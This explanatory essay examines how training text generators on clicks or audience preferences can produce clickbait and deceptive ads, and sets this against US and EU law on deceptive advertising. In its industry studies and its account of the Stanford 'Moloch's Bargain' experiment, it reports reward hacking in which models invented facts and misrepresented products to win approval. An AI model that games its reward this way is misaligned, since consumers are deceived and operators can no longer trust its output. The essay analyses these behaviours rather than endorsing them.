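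In *From What Works to Why It Works*, which draws on 23,437 tested headlines, standard training on the test results raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. Hyperbole also increased, and vocabulary narrowed. Sudhir reports that DPO, the method the Alibaba team used, made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as common. In the formula above, a rise from 0.7% to 43.7% corresponds to a ratio of d to β of 4.7, close to the 5 in the invented example. Real training need not reach the formula's ideal, but shifts of that size do occur.

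"Shocking" is not a false claim, however, and may fairly describe some stories. The figures count words, so they do not show how many headlines misrepresented their articles or whether readers want nearly half of all headlines to be shocking. A word that helped in a few tests could lose its effect once it is everywhere, while a reward learned from those tests would stay the same.

The proposed remedy adds explanations to the training. In *Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2025), a language model proposes and tests hypotheses about what makes content succeed, and the validated ones guide the model that writes the headlines. *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that human evaluators preferred the guided headlines 38% of the time and the standard ones 31.5%. Clickbait also fell even though the method did not target it, so at least some of the standard model's sensationalism came from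 an error about what people like.

A study from the Chinese technology company Baidu comes closer to measuring deception. In *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write headlines for a news and video feed with over 100 million daily users. Its reward model learned from 8 million pairs of headlines with different click-through rates. The full reward also favoured variety and penalized headlines that a separate model classified as unsafe or unfaithful to the content. The researchers removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. They measured faithfulness with an entailment score, which reflects how well the source content supports the headline.

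| Version of the headline writer | Predicted click score | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 9.16 | 75.66 |
| Full reward | 11.38 | 80.17 |
| Full reward without the faithfulness term | 12.79 | 47.32 |

Without the faithfulness term, the writer got its higher click score by producing what Chen, Cheng and colleagues describe as clickbait and hallucinations, a result they call reward hacking. This is the best evidence here that the reward can favour unfaithful text. They report no live test of that version, so it is unknown whether real readers would have clicked more. With the term in place (middle row), predicted clicks and faithfulness both rose, and the gain in predicted clicks was about three fifths of the gain without the term.

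Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, decided against this kind of training for its push notifications. In *PushGen*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) explored both DPO and reinforcement learning. They observed that clicks respond strongly to celebrity names and specific numbers, and that training can amplify this until the model adds details that aren't in the video. They give no error rate. The company instead trained the writer on selected past notifications and used a click predictor to choose among its candidates. CTR still rose by 14.08% on the notifications that the system replaced. As the best-of-ten calculation shows, selection can also favour invented details, but only those that the writer already produces without DPO or reinforcement learning.

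### When honesty pays

A seller who wants to stay in business has reasons to avoid misleading buyers. In the invented backpack example, the accurate ad led to 16 sales and the false "waterproof" ad to 28. If each sale brings $15 of profit before advertising costs, the accurate ad earns $240 and the false one $420. If a returned bag wipes out the profit on the sale and costs a further $10, the false ad loses its lead once about 26% of its buyers return the bag. Repeat business could matter more. If each satisfied buyer later brings in over $11.25 of extra profit and disappointed buyers bring in none, the accurate ad earns more even if nobody returns a bag.

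Concern for reputation discourages misleading claims only if buyers discover the problem, blame the seller and can respond. A company that plans to change its name next month has little to lose. Even when honesty is more profitable, a click reward doesn't reflect this. The waterproof ad still gets more clicks, however many bags buyers return. The seller's interest in its reputation affects the text only if someone adds returns or later purchases to the reward, or rejects the ad before it runs.

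tecunningham (2023) argues in *Ranking by engagement* that engagement measures immediate appeal, and that the most appealing content is often the most disappointing. Low-quality content typically drives users away, so platforms often add other measures of quality to their rankings. Bie and colleagues note that poor notifications lead people to turn notifications off or uninstall the app. They kept a past notification for training only if it met conditions that a misleading one would often fail, including that more than half of its views were long and fewer than 1% of viewers reacted with strong dislike.

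Baidu's live test measured dwell time, the time users spend, as well as clicks. Click-through rate rose by 2.57% and dwell time by 0.87%, which the researchers take as proof that the headlines were more than clickbait. The result suggests that readers weren't put off by what they found. But dwell time rose by less than clicks, so the average reader may have spent slightly less time on each item.

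Readers can also become wary before they click. Once enough sellers have advertised leaky bags as "waterproof", the word attracts fewer people, and the advantage d shrinks. That protects buyers but hurts the company whose bag really is waterproof. A reward model trained on older clicks will keep favouring the word until someone retrains it.

### A game between quality and tricks

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, analyse these opposing pressures as a game. Several creators each choose how much quality, q, and how much gaming, g, to put into a piece of content. Gaming means any trick that raises engagement but makes the content worse for the reader, such as a sensational title. In the paper's simplest example, the three quantities that matter are

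engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + γg, with γ between 0 and 1

value to the reader = q − g/t + α

Gaming takes less effort than quality because γ is below 1. The reader's tolerance for tricks is t, and α is the value of content made with no effort. The platform shows the reader the most engaging piece whose value to the reader is at least zero, and the creator of that piece earns 1.

Suppose t and α are both 1. The reader will then accept content with gaming of up to 1 even if it has no quality. Gaming takes less effort than quality as a way to gain engagement, so creators raise gaming to 1 before they add any quality. To raise it to 1.5, they must add 0.5 of quality to keep the reader. Quality and gaming therefore rise together. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for any case in which readers share the same tolerance and gaming takes some effort, so the most sensational content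 in such a market also has the highest quality.

Whether creators compete mainly on gaming or quality depends largely on readers' tolerance for gaming, t. If α stays at 1, gaming costs a tenth as much as quality, and t is 10, creators can raise gaming to 10 without any quality. That much gaming costs the entire prize of 1, so nobody invests in quality. If t is instead 0.1, readers refuse content with gaming above 0.1 unless quality offsets it, and each further unit of gaming requires ten units of quality, so creators compete almost entirely on quality.

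Raising the cost of gaming can lower quality. With t and α at 1, if gaming is free, a creator can spend the whole prize on quality and reach a level of 1. If gaming costs half as much as quality, the same money buys only a third of a unit of quality, because the rest goes on the gaming needed to compete. Ranking by quality avoids this problem, since gaming no longer earns anything, but platforms often cannot observe quality directly.

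If readers share the same tolerance and α is positive, engagement ranking leaves them worse off than if the platform picked at random from acceptable content. Creators competing for engagement add tricks until readers get little or no value, whereas random selection gives creators no reason to use tricks. When tolerance varies between readers, either system can be better for them.

The paper's empirical support is weaker than its theory. In survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, tweets that readers judged angrier tended to have more favourites, with a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed. The researchers use anger as a measure of gaming and favourites as a measure of quality. But a favourite is a form of engagement, so the correlation may just mean that anger attracts favourites.

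Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies by assuming readers can judge content before they consume it. This assumption is crucial when the model is applied to deceptive advertising. In the model, readers limit gaming because they notice it and refuse the content. But a false claim that a bag is waterproof raises the value readers expect, so they can refuse only later, by returning the bag, avoiding the brand or leaving the platform. Until then, nothing in the model forces the seller to match the false claim with a better product.

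## What the law counts as deceptive advertising

In the United States, a regulator can act against the "fully waterproof" ad before any buyer has been harmed. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices but does not define deception in general. The FTC explained how it understands the term in its Policy Statement on Deception, an October 1983 letter to a congressional committee that drew together the principles of its earlier cases. Under the statement, an ad is deceptive if it contains a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if the misleading part is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do about a product.

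Two of the five commissioners dissented. Before 1983, according to a Lumen Learning textbook, a statement needed only a "capacity to deceive" to count as deceptive, and one court had described the Act as protecting even "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous". Critics of the new wording feared it would make deception harder to prove.

### Claims, omissions and practices

A representation can be express or implied. A footnote in *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992), a ruling on cheese ads by the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, illustrates the difference with two deceptive ads for a car that gets 10 miles per gallon. The first ad says the car gets 30, which is an express claim. The second names the car the "Miser", shows it driving past one gas station after another and calls it inexpensive to operate. This is an implied claim, because viewers will conclude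 that the car uses little fuel although no sentence in the ad says so.

The law compares a claim with the facts about the product. So far, "fabrication" and "misrepresentation" have referred to claims not supported by the facts the model received, and the two standards can give different results. If the backpack company's own product sheet wrongly lists the bag as waterproof, an ad that repeats the mistake is deceptive even though the generated text matches the model's input.

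Sellers do not have to disclose everything a buyer might like to know. Leaving out a fact is deceptive when buyers need it to avoid being misled by the rest of the ad or by their own reasonable expectations about the product. In one case that the FTC cites, a dealer sold late-model used cars at close to list price without revealing how previous users had treated them. Some buyers were likely to assume that nothing had seriously reduced the cars' value. In another case, the FTC dismissed a complaint about unmarked crafts sold in Alaska because its lawyers had not shown that customers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand.

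The word "practice" covers conduct such as bait and switch, in which a seller attracts customers with an offer it does not intend to honour. Under one FTC principle, a seller that makes its first contact with a customer through deception may break the law even if the customer learns the truth before paying. This is directly relevant to training for clicks, because an accurate product page would not necessarily excuse a false ad that drew the click.

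### Why the FTC need not prove intent or harm

"Likely to mislead" describes an ad's probable effect, so the FTC does not have to show that the seller meant to deceive anyone or that anyone believed the claim. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit confirmed both points in January 2026 when it ruled against Corpay, a fuel-card company formerly called FleetCor. The FTC's *Complaint Counsel's Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026) reproduces the opinion. The judges explained that an ad can be likely to deceive even if no customer complains. This matters for products such as the heart supplement, whose buyers may never find out whether it worked.

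The FTC does not require separate proof of injury. If a false claim is material, meaning it is likely to change people's choices, some people will probably buy something they otherwise would not have bought. The FTC therefore describes materiality and injury as "different names for the same concept".

Evidence of a seller's intent still helps the FTC, which presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it, and that an implied claim is material if the seller meant to make it. The FTC may be unable to use these presumptions when a text generator produces a misleading phrase that nobody at the company planned, but it can still argue from the text itself and from how readers are likely to interpret it.

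### Whose understanding counts

A reasonable consumer does not have to be an expert, but sellers are not responsible for every misunderstanding. In a 1963 decision, the FTC observed that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A bakery elsewhere may still use the name, because those people are too few and too unrepresentative to make the name deceptive.

However, an interpretation can be reasonable even if most people do not share it. The FTC considers a material practice deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. The Statement doesn't define "significant minority" as a percentage. If a million people see an ad and 15% of them take a false claim from it, the ad has misled 150,000 people. A majority rule would not count that ad as deceptive, so sellers could write ads aimed at the minority they could fool.

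For the same reason, a seller whose words have two reasonable meanings, one true and one false, is liable for the false one. Training on clicks could favour such wording, because some readers will click on a phrase they take as a bigger promise, while the seller can still defend it on a narrower reading.

When an ad targets a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would respond. If a company markets a cure to the terminally ill, for example, the FTC takes into account that hope may make them more susceptible to exaggerated claims. It judges a prescription drug ad aimed at doctors by what doctors know. Its other examples include children and the elderly. The FTC doesn't list people in debt, but it says its categories are only examples, and the same reasoning fits them. An offer to "wipe out what you owe" may seem realistic to someone facing eviction, even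 if it may sound exaggerated to someone with savings.

The FTC applies this approach to a practice that "affects or is directed primarily to" a particular group. The word "affects" could matter for automated advertising. Suppose a platform's delivery system begins to show an ad for a supposed cure mainly to cancer patients because they click on it. The patients' understanding of the ad would arguably set the standard even if the advertiser had never asked for that audience.

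### The whole message and its fine print

The FTC judges an ad by its net impression, meaning what the whole message conveys, rather than by the literal truth of each sentence. Quoting a court, it says it looks at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". A Listerine label said that the mouthwash kills germs by the millions, directly before mentioning colds and sore throats. The FTC found that this placement implied that Listerine could cure or prevent colds because it kills germs. Ads for the painkiller Anacin similarly implied that science had proved its superiority, although they generally did not use the word "established".

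For the same reason, fine print rarely corrects a false impression. Reasonable consumers may read only the headline and miss a correction further down. Carlton Fields' *False Ad Suit Shows Need for Clear, Conspicuous Disclosure*, a law firm's commentary on the Corpay case, adds that even a conspicuous disclosure should not contradict the main claim. A money-back guarantee does not cure deception either, because the buyer must spend time and money to return a large purchase.

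Disclosures outside the headline are sometimes enough, depending on what people will actually notice and understand. In a case about Litton, a manufacturer that advertised a survey of service technicians, the FTC held that small print was acceptable for disclosing that the technicians serviced Litton and one other brand, because that detail had limited relevance. Small print was not acceptable for disclosing that the survey covered only agencies Litton had authorized, because the headline had given a misleading picture of who took part. In another case, the main text of a contest ad corrected a possibly misleading headline, since nobody could enter without reading that text.

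Checking a generated ad sentence by sentence against a product sheet will therefore miss some deception. Headline generators pose a particular problem because many people will see the headline without the text meant to qualify it.

### Puffery and evidence

The FTC generally doesn't pursue puffery unless the context leads people to take it seriously, as happened with the "electronic miracle" antenna. It also rarely pursues subjective claims about taste, feel, appearance or smell, or accurate statements of opinion when people understand the opinion's source and limits.

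An opinion can be deceptive if the person expressing it does not honestly hold it. This rule is a problem for text generators, which can easily write in the voice of a satisfied customer. Alibaba's model, for example, produced the title "Finally Found an Efficient Heated Knee Wrap!" That title would be a problem under the US test if shoppers took it for a real customer's opinion, because no customer had formed that opinion.

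According to an earlier FTC decision, puffery is a kind of claim for which neither the regulator nor the consumer would expect documentation. Objective claims, which evidence could confirm or refute, require substantiation, the evidence an advertiser must have before making the claim. The FTC treats a lack of substantiation as deception in its own right, because most ads that make objective claims, such as "fully waterproof," imply that the seller has grounds for them.

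Suppose a text generator claims that an untested backpack is waterproof, and a test months later shows that it is. The ad was true, but it was deceptive when it ran because the company had no evidence for the claim. To establish that generated claims were lawful, the company therefore needs to know which ones it had evidence for on the day of publication, as well as which ones are true.

How much evidence a company needs depends partly on the ad. According to *Has the FTC Changed the Game on Advertising Substantiation* (2011), an outline by the law firm Arnold & Porter, a company whose ad mentions a level of support must have at least that much. Phrases such as "studies show" and "doctors recommend" count, and so do pictures of people in lab coats. If the ad implies no particular level, the FTC essentially weighs costs and benefits to decide what evidence the company should have had. So if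 a model adds "tests prove" to an ad because the phrase sounds convincing, the company must have tests.

### Which claims matter to buyers

A false claim is unlawful only if it is material, but the FTC presumes that many claims are material unless the seller shows otherwise. It presumes this of every express claim, reasoning that businesses do not usually pay to promote features nobody cares about. It also presumes materiality if the seller knew, or should have known, that a claim was false or that an ordinary buyer would need a fact the ad left out. Claims that significantly involve health or safety are material, as are claims about a product's central characteristics, including its purpose, effectiveness and cost. Claims about durability, performance, warranties or quality are also likely to be material.

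For other claims, the FTC may need evidence that the claim matters to buyers, such as a reliable survey, credible testimony or the fact that products with the advertised feature sell for more than comparable ones without it. The FTC does not judge whether buyers are right to care. A false claim that a backpack is waterproof is material if it influences a buyer's choice, even if that buyer lives in a desert.

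Companies that optimize ads may themselves produce evidence that a claim affects consumers' behaviour. If an A/B test shows that people click more often when an ad calls a bag waterproof, the company has measured that effect. Clicks are weaker evidence than purchases, but a company that chose the ad because the claim drew more clicks would find it awkward to argue that the claim made no difference.

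### Kraft's five ounces of milk

In the early 1980s, Kraft was losing customers to cheaper imitation cheese slices. It responded with ads saying that each Kraft Single, a slice of processed cheese, was made from five ounces of milk. This was true, but processing removed about 30% of the milk's calcium, and most imitation slices contained roughly as much calcium as Kraft's.

One television ad featured a mother who had considered buying the imitation slices. "Kraft has five ounces per slice," she explained, "So her little bones get calcium they need to grow." Milk filled a glass to a five-ounce mark, and the image then became part of the package label. The FTC found that the ad implied a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk and more calcium than most imitation slices. Kraft conceded that both claims would be false if the ad made them. A second ad, set during a class photograph,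 did not mention imitation slices, and the FTC found that it implied only the claim about milk.

Kraft later changed "has" to "is made from" and, near the end of the campaign, added in small type that a slice had 70% of the calcium. The administrative judge who first heard the case found these corrections too confusing and inconspicuous to change the impression. The Seventh Circuit upheld the FTC's findings. The court accepted that each statement about the milk was literally true, but most consumers would not know that processing removes calcium, and the ads implied that all of it remained. The true statement about the backpack's sailing-jacket fabric misleads in the same way, by leading readers from a fact about the material to a false conclusion about the finished product.

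The parties also disagreed about materiality. In Kraft's surveys, 71% of respondents rated calcium extremely or very important in their decision to buy the slices. Kraft replied that this showed only that people cared about calcium, not about the difference between 70% and 100% of the amount in the milk. In another of its surveys, 1.7% said they would stop buying the slices if they learned of the loss.

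Kraft was right that caring about a subject does not prove that a particular claim about it changed anyone's choice. But its 1.7% figure concerned whether people would stop buying the product, not whether the claim had persuaded them to start. The FTC also had evidence from Kraft's behaviour. The television network ABC, Kraft's own advertising agency and a consumer group had all raised concerns, yet an executive recommended leaving the text alone because sales were growing, "due in large part to the copy". The court considered it reasonable to infer that Kraft itself thought the claim sold cheese.

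The FTC's order prohibited the ads as they stood and required scientific evidence for future calcium and nutrition claims about all of Kraft's cheese products. Kraft could still advertise the milk. The court suggested that Kraft could say a slice had the calcium of 3.5 ounces of milk, or prominently disclose the loss of calcium. In 1993, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, as Stolle notes in *The FTC's Reliance on Extrinsic Evidence in Cases of Deceptive Advertising* (1995).

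### The fuel cards that took back their promises

The FTC sued FleetCor in December 2019 over ads for credit cards that businesses use to buy fuel. The ads promised discounts and control over spending, but the small print and the company's practices took much of that away.

| The promise | What customers got |
|---|---|
| 5¢ off each gallon, with Chevron, Texaco and four other brands named as accepting the card | No discount at those six brands, and a limit of 2,000 gallons a quarter elsewhere |
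| Up to 6¢ off each gallon wherever Mastercard is accepted | 3¢ off within a much smaller network, and up to 3¢ more depending on monthly volume |
| "Fuel Only" cards | Cards that could also buy snacks and beer; 10% of in-store transactions were for something other than fuel |
| "No transaction fees" | Three fees that applied to transactions or gallons under certain conditions |

FleetCor, which renamed itself Corpay in March 2024 while its appeal was pending, argued that its disclaimers left room for doubt about whether the discount ads were deceptive. The judges accepted that a disclaimer can sometimes correct an ad, but only if it is prominent and clear enough to change what the ad appears to promise. Corpay's disclaimers were so small that its employees had special enlarged versions. Their terms were also vague, and in some ads they excluded the brands displayed above them.

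Corpay also described its customers as sophisticated and pointed to FedEx and Coca-Cola, but large companies made up at most 10% of its business. About three quarters of customers had ten cards or fewer, and Corpay's training materials described small-business owners who were short of time. A careful purchasing department might well have understood the small print, but it was not the typical audience.

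Some of Corpay's ads promised savings of "up to" a certain amount, but most did not include the words "up to". The ads that did could not excuse the others, because each ad is judged separately. The same reasoning would apply to a company that publishes a thousand generated variations of an ad. If 990 are accurate, the other ten can still be deceptive.

The district court ruled against Corpay without a trial because it considered the evidence so one-sided that none was needed. In January 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld that ruling on all five counts against the company, two of which concerned unexpected fees. It also upheld a permanent injunction that bans deceptive advertising and requires express consent to charges. It sent one claim against the chief executive, Ronald Clarke, back to the lower court. Clarke's personal liability, unlike Corpay's, depended on what he knew, and the FTC had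 not shown beyond dispute that he knew about the "Fuel Only" misrepresentation.

### Europe's average consumer

EU law reaches similar results with a different test. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice is misleading if it contains false information or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer, even when the information is factually correct. The practice must also be likely to cause the consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, a requirement similar to materiality in the US test.

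A dispute about pasta closely resembles Kraft. The discount supermarket Lidl sold pasta in packaging that emphasized its Italian origin and stated that the wheat was milled in Italy, but a significant share of the wheat came from elsewhere. Italy's competition authority fined the company €1 million in 2019 because shoppers were likely to assume that the wheat was Italian too. The authority wanted the wheat's foreign origin to appear as prominently as the pasta's Italian origin, or at least on the same side of the packet.

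In *Lidl Italia Srl v Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2026), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), started from the premise that the packaging was misleading. It considered whether Italy could punish Lidl under general consumer law when specific rules on food information also applied. According to Mondaq's *CJEU confirms dual liability for misleading food labelling*, Italy could. This makes a large difference to the penalty, which ranges from only €3,000 to €24,000 under Italy's food rules.

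Under the directive, a company also misleads if it omits material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or provides it unclearly or too late. Courts consider the limits of the medium, so a short ad need not include everything. In the CJEU's *NEW Niederrhein Energie und Wasser* (2025), an electricity supplier's online calculator generated a price for each visitor but left out a surcharge that some customers would have to pay. The general terms mentioned the surcharge, with a local rate of 25%. The court applied the ordinary rules to these individually generated offers and held that the existence of such a surcharge was material information.

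The directive's average consumer is reasonably well informed, attentive and careful, and courts must allow for social, cultural and linguistic differences. The CJEU quotes the directive's explanation that this is not a statistical test. National courts use their own judgment to decide how the typical consumer would react. The FTC's significant minority has no obvious counterpart in this test. If a quarter of readers misunderstood an ad, the FTC could call it deceptive, while a European court might conclude that the typical consumer had understood it.

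However, the law does not assume that the average consumer is perfectly rational. Compass Banca, an Italian bank, offered customers an unrelated insurance policy as they signed for a loan. Italy's competition authority fined it €4.7 million, arguing that this presentation led people to see the loan and the insurance as a single package. An Italian court then asked whether EU law should take account of research on how people's reasoning goes wrong. In November 2024, the CJEU replied that cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgment, can impair the average consumer's decisions. But a risk of bias is not enough; it must be established that the practice materially distorted behaviour in the specific situation.

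Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call this a cautious update, consider the threshold rather high, and expect national courts to disagree about what it requires. According to the summary of the ruling in IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), offering a loan and insurance together is not unfair in all circumstances, but an authority that has found such a practice unfair can require a reasonable pause between the two contracts.

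The average consumer can also change over time. In a case about Spanish mortgages, under separate rules on unfair contract terms, the CJEU left it to Spain's Supreme Court to determine whether falling interest rates or a well-known 2013 ruling had changed how much borrowers knew and noticed, according to IEU Monitoring (2025). In advertising, a phrase that misleads people when it is new may likewise stop misleading them once they know how sellers use it, and a court relying on old assumptions about consumers could overestimate or underestimate how easily they are misled.

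The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005) gives separate protection to people who are easier to mislead. An ad directed at a particular group must not distort the behaviour of that group's average member. Even when an ad addresses everyone, a further rule can protect a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. As Ondrejová explains in *Definition of a particularly vulnerable consumer under Directive 2005/29/EC*, this rule also requires that the trader could reasonably foresee the effect on the group.

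Debt is not among the listed sources of vulnerability. However, when the Italian authority assessed how serious Compass Banca's conduct was, it took into account the financial pressure on people who ask for loans, who often need money quickly. Some scholars cited by Hinrichs and De Hert want EU law to treat vulnerability as something anyone can experience. They argue that digital systems can detect, amplify or even create weaknesses. A system that learns which wording works on which person may find a susceptible group that legislators and traders have not identified.

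The UK kept the average consumer test after it left the EU. Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) explains that the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaces the regulations that had implemented the directive with equivalent provisions. An ad that misleads under the directive will therefore usually mislead under the Act. British courts may consider the Compass Banca ruling but do not have to follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU.

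### Do judges know what consumers think?

Kraft mainly objected that the FTC had decided what the cheese ads implied simply by watching them. It wanted the FTC to rely on outside evidence, such as surveys or copy tests, whenever it alleged an implied claim. Kraft argued that five commissioners, most of them lawyers, were poor judges of what shoppers take from a television ad, especially after reading in a complaint which hidden message to look for. In lawsuits between companies over misleading ads, courts generally do require outside evidence of implied claims.

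The Seventh Circuit replied that implied claims range from the obvious to the barely discernible. The FTC can identify the obvious ones by its own reasoned analysis, but it may not hold advertisers liable for meanings that hardly anyone would find. This rule makes sense for an ad like the "Miser", where a survey would add little. It helps less with the cases in between, because people can disagree about whether an implication is obvious. Kraft had run a survey after the campaign started, and almost none of the respondents reported seeing the alleged claims. The FTC had criticized the survey's methods, and the court thought repeated warnings from outsiders should have made Kraft doubt the result.

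Judges can be wrong about what shoppers reasonably believe. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Does 100% Grated Parmesan Cheese Contain Any Other Ingredients* describes a lawsuit over containers labelled "100% Grated Parmesan Cheese". The district court thought it unreasonable for shoppers to believe that the product was all cheese because, it reasoned, people know from common sense that cheese needs refrigeration. The appeals court pointed out that many cheeses do not.

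Uncertainty about how the FTC will interpret ads also harms honest advertisers. Judge Daniel Manion, who agreed with the result in Kraft, worried that companies unable to predict the FTC's reading would run ads that say little or nothing about the product. Comparisons between products, which are useful to buyers, would be most at risk. An overcautious developer could produce the same effect by penalizing a model for every claim that might be false. The model would learn to write slogans like "The only backpack you will ever love" and omit useful details, such as the backpack's laptop sleeve.

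Sellers could easily get around a fixed list of forbidden statements, though it would be more predictable. If the law banned only false sentences, Kraft's ads would have been legal. If it banned the word "waterproof" for bags that leak, a seller could write "keeps your laptop dry in any storm" or show the bag under a waterfall. A federal appeals court, quoted in the FTC's Statement, reasoned that the FTC must be able to consider the impression made by a whole ad, including its images and sounds. Otherwise, it would have little power against "crafty advertisers" who conveyed a deceptive message without putting it into words.

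This argument is stronger when software writes the ads. A human copywriter has to think of a way around the rule and may have scruples about using it, but a model trained on clicks can get around it without ingenuity or bad intentions. If readers click more when an ad suggests that a bag is waterproof, and training penalizes only the word "waterproof", optimization will favour other wording that suggests the same thing.

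The FTC could make the standard more predictable without reducing it to a list. Kraft could ask the FTC for an advisory opinion on whether a planned ad complied with its order, although that would hardly be practical for thousands of generated variations. Stolle proposed that the FTC issue interpretive rules. The court in Kraft thought there was a compelling policy case for using outside evidence as a rule, and both the court and Manion urged the FTC to settle on a consistent method for consumer surveys. Advertisers could then check in advance what people take from an ad, and would still be responsible for the impression it creates.

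## The Stanford experiment on sales pitches, campaigns and posts

In October 2025, two Stanford researchers tested whether language models become more deceptive when they train on an audience's choices. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and trained them on the texts that a simulated audience preferred. After comparing the models' writing before and after training, they concluded that the models won approval at the expense of honesty, even though the models were instructed to stick to the facts. Moloch is a god said to have demanded child sacrifice. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain?"* traces the title to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everyone worse off.

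### Film characters as shoppers

The experiment used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For the sales task, a model received the description of an electronics product on Amazon and wrote a one-paragraph pitch. For the other tasks, it worked from a congressional candidate's biography or a news article. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The sales instructions called for a pitch that encourages customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description", and the other tasks had similar instructions.

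OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 personas. The personas came from a dataset of film characters and included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the comedy *Galaxy Quest*. In the sales task, each persona read two pitches for the same product, commented on them and chose one.

This arrangement may favour invented features more than a real shop would. The personas saw the pitches but not the product description, so they could not check claims, and they had to buy something. Their prompt also presented the pitches as being for two different products, although both described the same one. A persona therefore had good reason to treat a feature mentioned in only one pitch as a real difference between the products.

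### Training on winners and on comments

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two texts for each item, the personas vote, and the researchers discard the loser. The model then trains to imitate the winner by reducing this loss:

L(winners) = − average of log π(winning text | item)

Here π(winning text | item) is the probability that the model, given the product, candidate or article, assigns to the winning text and the private reasoning it wrote before that text. The loss falls as this probability rises.

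The second method, text feedback, also uses the comments. A vote reveals only which pitch a persona preferred, while a comment might reveal that it liked the mention of battery life. The loss is

L(winners and comments) = L(winners) − λ · average of [log π(comment 1 | item, both texts) + … + log π(comment 20 | item, both texts)]

The model therefore also learns to predict what each of the 20 personas wrote about the two texts. The researchers set λ, the weight of the comments, to 1.

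Both methods are simpler than the reinforcement learning that produced AdLlama. They use no reward model and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, and they go through the training data only once.

### Small gains and mostly small harms

Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on the test items. A model that had not improved would win 50% of the time.

| Share of comparisons won | Qwen, winners only | Qwen, with comments | Llama, winners only | Llama, with comments |
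|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.1% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | 55.4% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.4% |

The researchers used an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to check the texts for problems. The next table uses the researchers' names for these problems and gives relative changes in brackets. "Disinformation" means any number or quantitative claim missing from the source, and "populism" means charged phrases such as "take back".

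| Problem flagged | Model | Before training | Winners only | With comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Populism (elections) | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
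| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

In sales, the large percentage increases come from very small numbers of pitches. Training Qwen on winning pitches raised the number flagged from about 9 to about 15 out of 1,024. Training Llama with comments raised it from about 23 to about 27, an increase of three before rounding.

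The biggest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number with invented figures rose from about 17 to 49. Llama's count fell from about 80 to 57 under the same method. After training, Llama's posts still contained invented figures slightly more often than Qwen's, so the 188.6% rise partly reflects how few of Qwen's posts had them before.

Imitating the winning posts cannot fully explain Qwen's increase. Even if the audience always preferred the post with the invented figure, choosing its favorite of two posts would at most double the share of such posts, to about 3.3%, but the model trained with comments reached 4.79%. Learning to write like the commenters may have changed its posts, or fine-tuning may have made it generally less careful. Training another copy on randomly chosen posts would help separate the audience's influence from the side effects of training, but El and Zou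 compared the trained models only with each other and with the untrained ones.

Deception did not consistently rise with success. In sales, the share of Qwen's pitches flagged as deceptive rose by 57.1% while its win rate barely changed, but Llama's share rose by only 5.7% when its win rate improved most. On social media, Llama won more often while inventing fewer figures.

The researchers report a strong positive correlation between gains and harms in eight of ten cases. But the tables give only three points for each case, one for the untrained model and one for each of its two trained versions. The untrained model scores zero on both scales, so if both trained models won more and were flagged more, the correlation will usually be high, whatever caused the increases.

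The pattern weakened further when El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models gained more from training in 10 of 12 comparisons, yet the harms rose in only 13 of 20, compared with 18 of 20 for the film characters. Populism and misrepresentation in sales rose every time. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

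### How the abstract combines the results

Most people will know the experiment from its abstract, which pairs each gain with one or two harms. Some of these pairs combine results from different models or training methods.

| Figures in the abstract | Where the gain comes from | Where the harm comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sales +6.3%, deceptive marketing +14.0% | Llama, winners only | Llama, with comments |
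| Vote share +4.9%, disinformation +22.3%, populist rhetoric +12.5% | Llama, with comments | Qwen, winners only |
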